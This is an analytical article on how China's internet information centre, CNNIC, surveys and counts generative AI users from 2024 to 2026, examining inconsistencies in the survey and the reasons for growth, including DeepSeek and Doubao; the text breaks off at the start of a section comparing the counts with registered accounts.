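# CNNIC's counts of generative AI users in China, 2023 to 2025

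## How CNNIC counts generative AI users

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) is a Chinese state body that runs the country's .CN internet domain and surveys how people in China use the internet. Since 2024 it has also used its telephone survey to estimate how many people use generative AI, which is software, such as chatbots, that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. Its published estimates rose from 230 million people in June 2024 to 602 million in December 2025 and more than 700 million in June 2026. These estimates cover people using any generative AI service in mainland China, whereas the user figures that technology companies announce describe accounts or activity on one service.

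### The institution and its two series of reports

CNNIC has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes the results twice a year in a numbered Statistical Report on China's Internet Development. The 54th has data for June 2024, the 55th for December 2024, the 56th for June 2025 and the 57th for December 2025. Each report covers many topics besides AI, from IP addresses to food delivery.

CNNIC appears to answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, though the evidence in its own publications is indirect. In the preface to *The 55th Statistical Report on China’s Internet Development* (2025), CNNIC thanks government departments and other bodies for their guidance and lists that ministry first, ahead of the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Bureau of Statistics and the Communist Youth League. Six months later, in the preface to the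 56th Statistical Report, *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), CNNIC still listed the ministry first but no longer included the internet regulator.

CNNIC's other series is a yearly report on generative AI alone, with editions in November 2024, October 2025 and September 2026. The first, *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2024）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2024), covers policy, investment, technology and business applications, with only a few pages on users. It was published in a series called "Industry and Information Technology Insights", which also points to the ministry. Its acknowledgements include a research centre at Baidu, the Chinese search company, for technical material but not for the survey. Baidu makes Ernie Bot, which the report found to be the most used chatbot.

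The two series of reports draw on the same survey. 王 and colleagues attribute their headline rate for June 2024, 16.4% of the population, to the 54th Statistical Report, but the list of core data at the front of CNNIC's *The 54th Statistical Report on China’s Internet Development* (2024) has no generative AI figure. A year later, the 56th Statistical Report had a chapter on generative AI but no total number of users, and the June 2025 total appeared in the generative AI report that October. Anyone compiling the user counts therefore needs both series of reports.

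### From a phone call to a national figure

CNNIC describes the survey in an appendix to the 55th Statistical Report. The target population is permanent residents of mainland China aged 6 or over who have a mobile phone, or a landline at home or in a dormitory. It excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

CNNIC samples landlines and mobile phones separately because neither alone reaches everyone. It samples each province independently, as its own stratum, so that every province is included. Within a province, it divides the mobile interviews among cities and prefectures in proportion to their population, and the landline interviews in proportion to the number of people aged 6 or over covered by landlines.

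CNNIC generates phone numbers by taking all the mobile prefixes in use in a city and adding random four-digit endings. It then shuffles the list and calls the numbers in order. It does the same for landlines, keeping only residential ones. Because random dialling needs no directory, an unlisted number has about the same chance of being called as any other. Interviewers use a computer-assisted system that displays the questions on a screen and saves the answers directly to a database.

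Survey respondents do not exactly match the makeup of the population, so CNNIC weights their answers. If women over 60 made up 9% of a province's population but only 3% of its respondents, each of their answers would count three times. CNNIC takes the population structure from provincial statistical bureaus and adjusts for several characteristics jointly, but does not list them. The official data are annual, while the survey is half-yearly. CNNIC acknowledges this mismatch but does not adjust for it.

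The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that internet users without a phone are too few to matter. CNNIC bases this on a study from the end of 2005, and it is probably safe now that mobile phones are nearly universal. The second is that, within each weighted group, people who answer an unknown number and stay on the line resemble those who do not. Weighting cannot correct for any such difference, and CNNIC gives no response rate in the appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how large the problem might be. CNNIC also does not explain how interviewers question a six-year-old, or whom they speak to in a household when they call a landline.

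### Internet users and the penetration rate

CNNIC defines an internet user as a resident aged 6 or over who has used the internet in the past six months. By that definition, China had 1.108 billion internet users in December 2024, or 78.6% of the population. An appendix table in CNNIC's *第 55 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), the Chinese edition of the same report, gives the share of individuals using the internet as 92.0%, based on a different calculation that takes account of how other countries report this indicator to the International Telecommunication Union.

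CNNIC reports users of most online activities as a share of internet users. For generative AI, the "penetration rate" throughout the series is the share of the whole population. The December 2024 count of 249 million is 17.7% of the population but about 22.5% of internet users, so comparing the published rate directly with that of an activity such as online shopping makes generative AI look less common than it is.

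The denominator also includes children under 6, whom the survey does not cover. The figures in CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the 57th Statistical Report, imply about 63 million of them. Leaving them out would raise the December 2025 rate from 42.8% to roughly 45%.

### The margin of error

CNNIC puts the maximum error for a proportion, such as the internet penetration rate, at 0.66 percentage points with 95% confidence. If it repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of its estimates would be within 0.66 points of the true share. In a population of 1.41 billion, 0.66% is about 9.3 million people. The maximum error was 0.67 points in the 54th Statistical Report and 0.66 again in the 56th.

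The appendix gives no sample size, but the margin implies one. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of respondents. It is widest when p is one half. Setting it to 0.0066 and solving gives

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0066² ≈ 22,000.

CNNIC probably interviewed more than 22,000 people. It says in a footnote to the 56th Statistical Report that the survey included more than 20,000 company employees, and the survey must also have reached students, farmers, shopkeepers and retired people. Weighting and stratification affect a survey's precision, so a larger sample can have the same margin of error as a simple random sample of 22,000. The number of employees also varies between rounds, and CNNIC reports only a little over 10,000 in the 57th.

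The margin of error for a change between two rounds is wider than for a single round, because both estimates carry error. For two independent samples of this size, it is at most about 0.93 percentage points, or 13 million people. The smallest rise in the series, 19 million between June and December 2024, exceeds this margin, and the later rises are many times larger than the margin.

But the margin covers only sampling error, and other figures from the same half-year suggest further errors. In June 2024, 王 and colleagues report, 350 million people (24.8% of the population) said they had heard of generative AI products. In December the figure was 331 million, or 23.5%, according to CNNIC. A real fall of 19 million is hard to believe, because the technology was constantly in the news. Among internet users aged 19 or under, the share using generative AI fell from 29.1% to 21.1% over the same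 six months, while it rose slightly among those in their twenties. Different product names in the question, a different mix of respondents or a change in weighting could each produce such changes. The 1.3-point fall in awareness is as large as the rise in use during 2024, so that rise deserves little confidence. An error of that size would make little difference to the 18.8-point rise that followed.

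### What the interviewers ask

王 and colleagues explain in a footnote that interviewers gave examples by name, such as ChatGPT, Ernie Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, a chatbot from the e-commerce company Alibaba, rather than asking people whether they had heard of or used "generative AI products". This is sensible, since plenty of people who use a chatbot every day would not recognise the technical term. The report counts people as users if they "said they had used" such a product.

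The count includes anyone who reports any use. A student who tried Ernie Bot once and an engineer who writes code with it all day each count as one user. People do not need an account to be counted, and a person with five chatbots on their phone counts once, which is an advantage over adding up company figures. However, people forget, and some may claim to have tried a fashionable product when they have not.

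The count can also miss people who use generative AI without noticing. CNNIC reports that 35% of Baidu's mobile search result pages contained AI-generated content by April 2025, up from 22% in January. Someone who reads an AI-generated answer at the top of a search page may well tell an interviewer that they have never used an AI product. China had 878 million search engine users at the end of 2024, so the number of such people could be large.

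CNNIC's headline figure does not show how often people use generative AI. In the 57th Statistical Report, CNNIC supplements the survey with app data from QuestMobile, a measurement firm, which put average use of phone makers' AI assistants at 5.7 minutes a month. Yet 41.4% of the generative AI users in the survey said they used an assistant built into a device, so some of them must use generative AI very little.

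### How the wording changed

The published descriptions of a user are not the same from round to round.

| Survey round | Source | Description of users | Time window given | Products mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 王 and colleagues | People who said they had used a generative AI product | None | ChatGPT, Ernie Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, as examples in the interview |
| December 2024 | CNNIC, 55th Statistical Report | Users of generative AI products | None | None in the section on users |
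| June 2025 | CNNIC, 56th Statistical Report | Users of generative AI products, with no total | None | Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Kimi, in a discussion of the market |
| December 2025 | CNNIC, 57th Statistical Report | People who had used a generative AI product or service | Past six months | Apps, built-in assistants, web pages, desktop programs and plug-ins inside other apps |

The time window is the clearest difference. Read literally, the 2024 figure covers anyone who had ever used a product, while the December 2025 figure covers only those who had used one in the past six months. If the definition did change, the figures understate growth. The effect is unlikely to be large, because ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, little more than a year and a half before June 2024. CNNIC may also have used a six-month window all along, as it does for internet use in general, but not stated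 it until the 57th Statistical Report. It plots the rates for December 2024, June 2025 and December 2025 on one chart without noting a break in the series.

The difference in products is more troublesome because it could bias the comparison the other way. Interviewers in June 2024 gave Ernie Bot as an example, so a person who used only Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, might have answered no if nobody mentioned it. By June 2025 CNNIC could report that Doubao and DeepSeek had far more users than other products, which suggests that interviewers were by then asking about both. A question will find more users if it names the products people use, or if it includes phone assistants and plug-ins that respondents had not previously thought of as AI products. How much this added to the growth is unknown.

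The wording of the follow-up questions also changed in smaller ways. In the June 2025 results, 33.0% of users chose "generating pictures and videos" as a purpose of use. In December 2025 the label was "generating and processing" pictures and videos, and 47.8% chose it. Some of the increase must be real growth in the use of image tools, but the broader label probably explains part of it, since editing a photo is far more common than creating one from scratch.

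The 54th, 55th and 56th Statistical Reports describe the same target population, the same random dialling, the same kind of weighting and almost the same margin of error. Their method appendices do not include the questionnaire, the total sample size, the response rate or a list of the products interviewers named. CNNIC would need to publish the exact question from each round before anyone could separate growth in users from changes in how the question was asked.

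## The user counts from the end of 2023 to mid-2026

CNNIC's series on generative AI users begins in June 2024. CNNIC's 53rd Statistical Report, *第53次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2024), covers December 2023. It counts users of more than a dozen online activities, from instant messaging to online medical care, but its core data and table of activities include no count for generative AI. ChatGPT had been out for a year by then, so the series does not cover the early growth in use.

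| Survey date | Users | Share of population | Share of internet users (calculated) | Publication | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 230 million | 16.4% | 20.9% | Rate: CNNIC, 54th Statistical Report; count: 王 and colleagues, generative AI report | August 2024; November 2024 |
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | 22.5% | CNNIC, 55th Statistical Report | January 2025 |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 45.9% | Generative AI report | October 2025 |
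| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | about 54% | 57th Statistical Report | 2026 |
| June 2026 | more than 700 million | over 50% | about 62% | Generative AI report | September 2026 |

The last two calculated shares use the number of internet users in June 2025, 1.123 billion, so they are slightly too high if that number has grown since.

CNNIC's 54th Statistical Report, *第54次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2024), gives the June 2024 rate of 16.4% in a box on artificial intelligence near the end. CNNIC called it the penetration rate of "AI represented by large models" and explained in a footnote that it measured use of generative AI products. It gave no headcount there and did not say what the percentage was a share of. 王 and colleagues supplied the headcount and the base for the percentage three months later.

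CNNIC left the June 2025 total out of its 56th Statistical Report in July. In October, *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025) put the total at 515 million.

### The size of each rise

The count rose by 19 million in the second half of 2024, 266 million in the first half of 2025, 87 million in the second half of 2025 and roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026. As a share of the population, the first three rises were 1.3, 18.8 and 6.3 percentage points. More than half of the growth over the two years came in the first half of 2025.

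The rise in the second half of 2025 is almost seven times the 13-million margin of error for a change between two survey rounds, and the previous rise is about twenty times that margin.

It is less clear whether growth picked up again in 2026. Comparing two successive rises involves three survey rounds, with the middle one counted twice, so the margin of error is about 23 million people. The two rises, 87 million and roughly 100 million, differ by less than that. CNNIC's latest figure is "more than" 700 million, so the true difference could be larger, but the rounded figure is not enough to show that growth accelerated.

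### Did use grow in 2024?

In late 2024, the number of users rose by 19 million, while the number of people who had heard of generative AI products fell implausibly from 350 million to 331 million. If both changes were real, the number of people who had heard of these products but not used them would have dropped by almost a third, from 120 million to 82 million. Some of them could have become users, but that would not have reduced the number of people who knew of the products.

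CNNIC's figures for other activities give a further reason for doubt. CNNIC tracked 16 established online activities in both June and December 2024. The share of internet users rose for 13 of them and fell for three (instant messaging, online video and short video) that were already close to universal. The median rise among the 13 was 4.3 percentage points. The share using online office software rose by 6.1 points, as the number of users grew from 500 million to 570 million, and the share shopping online rose by 5.6 points. The share of internet users using generative AI rose by only 1.6 points, less than the rise for 11 of the 13.

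So many mature services are unlikely to have all grown sharply in the same half-year. A different mix of respondents, new weights or the time of year could have raised the December figures together and also produced the small rise in generative AI.

The breakdown by age is more troubling. CNNIC publishes the age structure of internet users and, for 2024, the share of each age group that used generative AI. Multiplying the two for each group and adding the results should come close to the total number of users. For June 2024, the sum is about 227 million, close to the published 230 million. For December, the groups under 60 add up to only about 210 million. CNNIC did not give a rate for people aged 60 or over, who would have to account for the other 39 million. That would mean a quarter of internet users in that age group used generative AI, compared with 5.4% in June.

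If older people had used generative AI at the June rate, the December total would be about 218 million, lower than in June. The breakdown by education also casts doubt on the reported increase. Between June and December, use rose from 44.0% to 47.0% among internet users with a college education but fell from 14.1% to 12.6% among everyone else. Those rates would produce the December total of 249 million only if the college-educated share of internet users had risen from about 23% to about 29% in six months.

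So CNNIC's breakdowns do not support its total for December 2024. The total may be too high, or CNNIC may have calculated the group rates on a different basis. Either way, the series does not establish that use grew in the second half of 2024. The number of generative AI users was plausibly between 210 and 250 million throughout that period.

### The jump in the first half of 2025

None of these problems is large enough to explain the rise after December 2024. If the true figure for that month was 218 million, the rise would be even larger, at nearly 300 million.

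A general upward shift in the survey cannot explain the increase either, because the counts for many established activities fell. Between December 2024 and June 2025, CNNIC's count of online literature readers fell from 575 million to 513 million, and its count of online education users from 355 million to 293 million. Online medical care lost about 25 million users and online music about 24 million. In the same round, the count of generative AI users rose by 266 million, more than doubling. The largest half-yearly rise among the 16 established activities in late 2024 was 71 million, for office software, little more than a quarter of that increase.

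A change in the wording of the question could have affected the count. 王 and colleagues define the June 2025 rate as the share of the whole population that had used a generative AI "product or service" in the past six months. If the six-month limit was new, it would have lowered the count, but adding "or service" could have raised it, as could a change in the products that interviewers named.

For wording alone to account for the rise, the December survey would have had to miss 266 million users, more than it found. Only 331 million people said in December that they had heard of such products, so at least 184 million of the June users would have had to say then that they had not. Some of them may have used an AI app without connecting it to the names the interviewer mentioned. But no change that CNNIC has documented comes close to explaining a rise of this size, and most of it was probably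 real.

### A share of the population, not of internet users

Some news reports mistakenly gave the 36.5% for June 2025 as a share of China's internet users; the correct share is about 46%. Applying 36.5% to the country's 1.123 billion internet users gives about 410 million people, 105 million fewer than the published count.

The 55th Statistical Report does not use the same base for all its percentages. Its core data list 418 million users of online medical care, or 37.7% of internet users, followed by 249 million users of generative AI, or 17.7% of the whole population. CNNIC states the change of base, but a reader scanning the list can easily miss it. A few dozen pages later, the charts of generative AI use by age and education are again based on internet users.

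The October 2025 report adds a third base for percentages. 王 and colleagues use "usage rate" for the share of generative AI users who use a particular product, but in a section on children it means the share of internet users at each stage of school. A percentage quoted from these reports can therefore be misread unless the reader checks what it is a percentage of.

### Education: a comparison that fails

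The same confusion affects the question of whether generative AI spread beyond the highly educated during the jump. CNNIC's figure for people with a college education was 47.0% in December 2024 and 37.5% in June 2025. The June figure combines 8.6% with a junior college education and 28.9% with a bachelor's degree or higher. If both totals were shares of generative AI users, the number of college-educated users would have risen from 117 million to 193 million. That would be 76 million of the 266 million users added, so about seven in ten of the net increase would have had no college education.

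But the two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningless. In December, 47.0% of college-educated internet users used generative AI. In June, 37.5% of generative AI users were college-educated.

A better estimate starts from June 2024, when the rates for the two education groups are consistent with the overall rate. That month, 44.0% of college-educated internet users and 14.1% of the rest used generative AI. The overall rate was 20.9%, so about 23% of internet users must have been college-educated. That gives about 110 million college-educated users of generative AI and 120 million others. By June 2025 there were about 193 million and 322 million, respectively. People without a college education accounted for about 202 million of the 285 million users added over the year, or seven in ten, which matches the result of the faulty sum only by coincidence.

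### The young users

Many of the people without a college education were still at school. 王 and colleagues found that 33.8% of generative AI users in June 2025 were 19 or under, the largest share of any age group. The table shows the June 2025 profile alongside the rates for 2024. Its last column gives the estimated share of internet users in each age group who used generative AI, assuming the age structure of internet users had not changed since December 2024.

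| Age | Internet users who used generative AI, June 2024 | Same, December 2024 | Share of all generative AI users, June 2025 | Estimated rate among internet users, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or under | 29.1% | 21.1% | 33.8% | 93% |
| 20–29 | 40.5% | 41.5% | 21.0% | 74% |
| 30–39 | 23.7% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 48% |
| 40–49 | 17.1% | 19.1% | 12.7% | 34% |
| 50–59 | 10.4% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 20% |
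| 60 or over | 5.4% | not given | 4.2% | 14% |

The pattern among people in their twenties and older is believable, since use rose in every age group and was still lower in older groups. The figure for the youngest group is implausible because it would mean that 93% of internet users aged 6 to 19 had used generative AI, including most six-year-olds who go online.

A separate national survey of minors, whose results 王 and colleagues reproduce, found much lower use in September 2024, at 13.9% of internet users in primary school, 23.2% in junior secondary school and 26.1% in senior secondary school. Those rates are fairly consistent with CNNIC's 21.1% for December 2024. Use among schoolchildren surely grew after that, but a rise from about a fifth to nearly everyone in nine months is hard to believe. Official guidance from May 2025 also limits primary pupils to using open-ended content generation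 with help from teachers or parents.

The more likely explanation is that the published age profile gives too much weight to young people. For instance, CNNIC might have weighted its respondents when calculating the total but not when calculating the profile. It has not said how it calculated the age or education breakdown of generative AI users.

If the figures are taken at face value, people aged 19 or under accounted for about 120 million of the 285 million users added between June 2024 and June 2025. Few of them would have had a college education, which leaves perhaps 80 to 100 million new adult users without one, about as many as the 83 million new users who had one. The seven-in-ten figure therefore depends heavily on schoolchildren, whose numbers are the least reliable part of the profile, and is not good evidence that generative AI had spread mainly to less educated adults.

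Women made up 52.4% of generative AI users in June 2025, whereas men were the majority of all internet users in December 2024, at 51.1%. 王 and colleagues nevertheless describe the sex ratios of the two groups as little different. If the ratio among internet users still held in June 2025, about 49% of women online used generative AI, compared with 43% of men. CNNIC did not publish the sex of users in its 2024 results, so it is unclear whether the gap was new.

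### What people use it for

Answering questions has been the most common use in every round. In June 2024, 王 and colleagues found that 62.2% of users asked a generative AI product questions. The share was 77.6% in December 2024, 80.9% in June 2025 and about 76% in December 2025, according to the 57th Statistical Report.

The first of these changes is suspiciously large, since the number of users stayed almost the same in that half-year. The share using generative AI as an office assistant also rose, from about a third to 45.5%, while the share using it for leisure fell from around 30% to 19.7%. A new list of answer options would be a simpler explanation than so many existing users changing their habits at once.

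The categories published for December 2024 and June 2025 match, so they are easier to compare. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Purpose | Share of users, December 2024 | Share of users, June 2025 | People, December 2024 (calculated) | People, June 2025 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 77.6% | 80.9% | 193 million | 417 million |
| Writing or processing text | 47.2% | 36.0% | 118 million | 185 million |
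| Meeting minutes and slides | 45.5% | 29.7% | 113 million | 153 million |
| Generating pictures and videos | 31.0% | 33.0% | 77 million | 170 million |
| Help with daily life | 24.6% | 30.0% | 61 million | 155 million |
| Leisure | 19.7% | 23.6% | 49 million | 122 million |
| Help with writing code | 14.8% | 10.3% | 37 million | 53 million |

The number of people using generative AI for office work and for coding rose, but more slowly than the total number of users, so both shares fell sharply. The number preparing minutes and slides rose by about 40 million, equal to 15% of the 266 million users added. The number using it as an assistant in daily life rose by about 93 million, or 35% of the users added. These are net changes, so they also reflect existing users who started or stopped using generative AI for a given purpose.

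The shift away from office work would make sense if many of the new users were schoolchildren. But if the survey's breakdowns overstate the number of young users, they probably overstate this shift too. The share of users who used generative AI for question answering fell to about 76% in December 2025, but here too the number of people rose. With 602 million users by then, that share was about 458 million people, some 40 million more than in June.

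## How the growth was linked to DeepSeek and domestic chatbots

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that soon drew attention worldwide. The number of generative AI users in China more than doubled in the first half of 2025. CNNIC credits the growth to several products, including Doubao and DeepSeek. Its survey results suggest that DeepSeek helps explain the timing of the growth, but that more people used Doubao.

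### From Ernie Bot to Doubao and DeepSeek

Baidu's Ernie Bot was the most used chatbot in CNNIC's survey in June 2024. 王 and colleagues found that 11.5% of internet users had used it, compared with 7.0% for ChatGPT and 3.8% for Google's Gemini. Two more Chinese products followed, each used by under 4%.

For June 2025, CNNIC changed the base of the percentages from internet users to generative AI users, so the results look very different from the earlier ones. Converting both sets into numbers of people makes them easier to compare.

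| Product | Company | Share of internet users, June 2024 | People, June 2024 (calculated) | Share of generative AI users, June 2025 | People, June 2025 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 11.5% | 126 million | 12.2% | 63 million |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 7.0% | 77 million | not given | – |
| Gemini | Google | 3.8% | 42 million | not given | – |
| 360 Zhinao | 360 | 3.7% | 41 million | not given | – |
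| Spark | iFlytek | 3.6% | 40 million | not given | – |
| Doubao | ByteDance | not given | – | 72.2% | 372 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | not given | – | 62.0% | 319 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | not given | – | 16.5% | 85 million |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | not given | – | 16.4% | 84 million |

Ernie Bot's percentage rose slightly, but its number of users halved. The six-month limit on the 2025 figures may explain part of that fall. Even so, the proportion of generative AI users who used Ernie Bot fell from more than half to about one in eight.

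王 and colleagues call the five products in the 2024 list "typical" and do not present them as the top five. They mention Doubao and Kimi elsewhere as products already on the market but give no figures for them. Doubao may have had very few users in June 2024 or tens of millions, so nobody can calculate its growth over the following year from CNNIC's data.

Baidu's involvement in the 2024 report is another reason for caution, as it may have influenced which products the report covered. Six of the eight case studies feature Baidu products or services. This does not show that the survey figure for Ernie Bot is wrong.

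OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so some of the 77 million people counted as its users may have been using an imitation or a local app that borrowed the name.

By June 2025 domestic products dominated. 王 and colleagues report that when CNNIC asked users which product they turned to first, 47.1% chose Doubao and 34.0% chose DeepSeek. At least 81% of users therefore turned first to a Chinese product, and the share is higher if any of the rest chose Yuanbao, Kimi or Ernie Bot.

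### What CNNIC said about the cause

In its 56th Statistical Report, published in July 2025, CNNIC reported that Doubao and DeepSeek were far ahead of other products. It also described DeepSeek's success abroad, saying that within 20 days of its launch DeepSeek had more than 30 million daily active users and had topped app stores in 140 countries and regions. CNNIC did not say that DeepSeek had caused the growth in generative AI users.

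CNNIC took the 30 million figure from the state news agency Xinhua, not from its own survey. The figure covers DeepSeek users worldwide on a single day, so it can't be used to calculate DeepSeek's share of the 266 million users added in China over six months. The better figure is CNNIC's own estimate that 62.0% of generative AI users, or about 319 million people, had used DeepSeek.

In October, 王 and colleagues went further, writing that the number of users had risen "thanks to" the rapid spread of products such as Doubao and DeepSeek in the first half of 2025. This causal claim is nearly circular, because the spread of the two most popular products is much the same thing as the growth in users. It doesn't explain why so many people started using them then. CNNIC has not published any results on why people began using generative AI or which product they tried first.

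### Why DeepSeek probably mattered

Timing is the best evidence for DeepSeek's role. Doubao and other Chinese chatbots were available to the public throughout 2024, but the number of users grew little, if at all, in the second half of that year. The number jumped in the next half-year, when DeepSeek released R1.

The size of the jump also suggests an unusual event. In December 2024, about 859 million internet users in China were not using generative AI. Over the next six months, the number of users rose by the equivalent of 31% of that group. About 608 million non-users remained in June 2025, and the increase over the following half-year was equivalent to only 14% of them. Growth therefore slowed much more than the shrinking pool of non-users would explain. A burst of publicity in early 2025 would produce this pattern, but a steady improvement in chatbots would not.

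Publicity would also explain where the new users came from. Taken at face value, CNNIC's awareness figures mean that well over 100 million of them had not heard of generative AI products six months earlier. Worldwide news coverage of a Chinese company could reach these people in a way that a better version of an existing chatbot would not.

DeepSeek also gained users too quickly to have drawn them only from other chatbots. By June 2025, 319 million people had used it, while 249 million had used any generative AI product by December 2024. At least 70 million of DeepSeek's users were therefore new to generative AI. The true number could be much higher if many earlier users never tried DeepSeek.

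Price and openness helped. In the 57th Statistical Report, CNNIC describes DeepSeek's models as free and open-source, which means that other companies can run them on their own computers and build them into their own products. Several did so within weeks:

- In February 2025 the game company NetEase introduced a character powered by DeepSeek into one of its online games.
- In March the appliance maker Midea launched an air conditioner that used R1.
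- The city of Hangzhou connected its digital tourist guide to DeepSeek, and the guide covers more than 40,000 service points.

Only one of CNNIC's examples, a writing app from the online publisher China Literature, includes figures on use. After the company added DeepSeek's R1 model, the app's daily users rose by more than 30%, and the average daily number of writers using its question-and-answer feature increased tenfold. These figures show that R1 could attract people to an existing product, but there is no comparison with similar apps that did not add it, and novelists are a small and unusual group.

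Integration of this kind probably increased the number of people using DeepSeek's model more than it increased CNNIC's count. A person who asks an AI tourist guide for directions or adjusts an air conditioner by voice may not realize they are using generative AI, let alone DeepSeek. A writer who uses R1 inside a writing app might name DeepSeek, the app or neither when an interviewer calls. The 62.0% figure could therefore understate use of DeepSeek's model, although it may be a reasonable measure of use of its chatbot.

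### Why DeepSeek does not deserve all the credit

Doubao had about 53 million more users than DeepSeek in June 2025. By the same calculation as before, at least 123 million of Doubao's users were new to generative AI, compared with at least 70 million of DeepSeek's. At least 34% of all generative AI users had used both products.

People were also more likely to settle on Doubao than on DeepSeek. The number who made Doubao their first choice was equal to 65% of the number who had used it in the past six months, compared with 55% for DeepSeek. Many people seem to have tried DeepSeek and then preferred something else, so Doubao probably did more to turn people into regular users.

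It is hard to separate the two effects, though. Someone who heard about DeepSeek on the news might have installed Doubao because a friend recommended it, and CNNIC would record only that they used Doubao. DeepSeek could have created much of the interest that Doubao benefited from. Doubao might also have grown rapidly in early 2025 without DeepSeek. CNNIC surveys only twice a year, so its totals do not show whether growth began before or after R1 came out.

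Other changes in the same months make the timing less conclusive. Baidu formally launched its AI search feature in January 2025, the month of R1's release, and added a "deep search" feature in May. 王 and colleagues argue that chatbots were turning from tools for conversation into tools for finding information, and most of the leading ones could search the web by then. This fits the survey, in which answering questions was by far the most common use.

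Before R1 appeared, companies had also begun cutting the prices they charged developers. Baidu reduced the price of its leading models by more than 90% in September 2024, and Alibaba cut the price of a model that interprets images by more than 80% that December. Cheaper models made it easier for other companies to add AI features to their products. CNNIC's figures do not show how many users these features added.

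Office software is a weaker explanation for the growth. Kingsoft, which makes the Chinese office suite WPS, offered AI tools for writing and presentations, and Microsoft had added AI throughout Office by May 2025. But using AI to write meeting minutes and make slides accounted for only a small part of the growth in the half-year.

DeepSeek was probably the main reason growth came so suddenly in early 2025, but the survey doesn't show that it brought in most of the new users by itself.

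### The "AI Plus" policy

Government policy is another possible explanation, in particular the "AI Plus" programme, which encourages AI use across the economy. However, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main document on the programme in August 2025, so that document cannot have caused the rise that CNNIC had already measured in June.

The government had already announced an "AI Plus" initiative in its annual work report in early 2024. In February 2025, the agency that oversees centrally owned state companies held a meeting to press them to adopt AI, and the government's March 2025 work report called for wide use of large models. Local governments had been active for longer. 王 and colleagues counted 16 provincial-level regions where authorities published AI plans between January 2023 and September 2024.

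These policies explain little of the jump in users. They may have helped companies develop and sell chatbots, but most were already in place in late 2024, when the number of users barely changed. They were also aimed mainly at industry, whereas the most common uses in the survey were personal ones, such as asking questions.

The August document could have contributed to later growth. By December 2025, according to CNNIC, 13.9% of employed internet users had work related to AI, up 3.1 percentage points in six months, and 38.1% of students in higher education were taking a degree or courses related to it. Some of these people must have started using generative AI for work or study. But CNNIC does not link either figure to the document, and the number of users grew far more slowly after it came out than before.

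### Older users and phone assistants in late 2025

In its account of the second half of 2025, CNNIC puts less weight on individual chatbots and emphasises the spread of generative AI to older and less educated people and the role of assistants built into phones. The generative AI chapter of its 57th Statistical Report divides users by type of product and no longer gives shares for individual products, so the survey results do not show whether DeepSeek kept the users it had gained.

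Multiplying CNNIC's age profile by the total number of users gives the change in each group.

| Age | Users, June 2025 (calculated) | Users, December 2025 (calculated) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or under | 174 million | 159 million | −15 million |
| 20–29 | 108 million | 128 million | +20 million |
| 30–39 | 102 million | 132 million | +30 million |
| 40–49 | 65 million | 91 million | +26 million |
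| 50–59 | 44 million | 61 million | +17 million |
| 60 or over | 22 million | 31 million | +9 million |

On these figures, people aged 30 or over account for nearly all of the net growth. But the fall among the youngest group is hard to believe, and the June profile probably included too many young people. If so, it also included too few adults, and the table overstates how many adults started using generative AI.

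Leaving out users under 20 gives a fairer test. Among the rest, the share aged 40 or over rose from 38% to 41%, so generative AI seems to have spread among older people, but more gradually than the table suggests.

The evidence on education is less clear. CNNIC reports that the number of users with a secondary education or less rose by 48 million, a little over half of the total increase. But the share of users with a college education also rose, from 37.5% to 38.6%, so the less educated group grew at a slower rate than the college-educated group.

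CNNIC also writes that phone makers' built-in assistants did much to spread generative AI. They probably brought in some new users, but most people did not depend on them. In December 2025, 86.0% of users had used a stand-alone generative AI app, so no more than 14%, or about 84 million people, relied entirely on other types of product. Users also spent an average of 143.2 minutes a month in AI companies' own apps, about 25 times as long as in phone makers' assistants.

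AI plug-ins inside other apps were between the two, averaging 34.7 minutes a month, up 69.6% in a year. People were using AI more in apps they already had, but the increase does not show how many of them were new to AI.

### Work and heavier use in 2026

The published explanations for the growth to June 2026 concern how people used generative AI rather than which chatbot they chose. In the Xinhua news story *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, 王 (2026) reported CNNIC's finding that use for daily life and office work had grown markedly. The number of times people used AI assistants and AI office apps had more than doubled in a year.

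That figure counts uses, not people. The number of generative AI users rose by about 36% over the same year, so much of the increase in activity probably came from people using these apps more often.

The survey gives some support to the idea that office work was becoming more important. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reported that 36% of users prepared work summaries, minutes or presentations with generative AI in June 2026, up from 32.5% six months earlier. That would mean an increase from about 196 million people to more than 250 million. But the share who asked questions stayed at 76%, a figure also given in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), and the shares for text and images hardly moved.

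Yicai Global also described smart hardware as an important channel through which AI reaches consumers, citing the 39% of internet users who had bought smart hardware online in the past six months, including 20% who bought wearable devices. But people who buy a smartwatch don't necessarily use generative AI on it, and many of the buyers were probably already using generative AI.

DeepSeek appears again in the 2026 coverage, but not as a cause of growth in China. Two of its models were among the six Chinese models that led a July ranking by OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The ranking measures how heavily those developers use each model, not how many people in China use chatbots.

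## How the counts compare with accounts, app use and other surveys

Published totals for generative AI use in China in 2025 range from 195 million to 3.1 billion. CNNIC's total is 515 million people. The totals differ mostly because they count different things.

### Registered accounts

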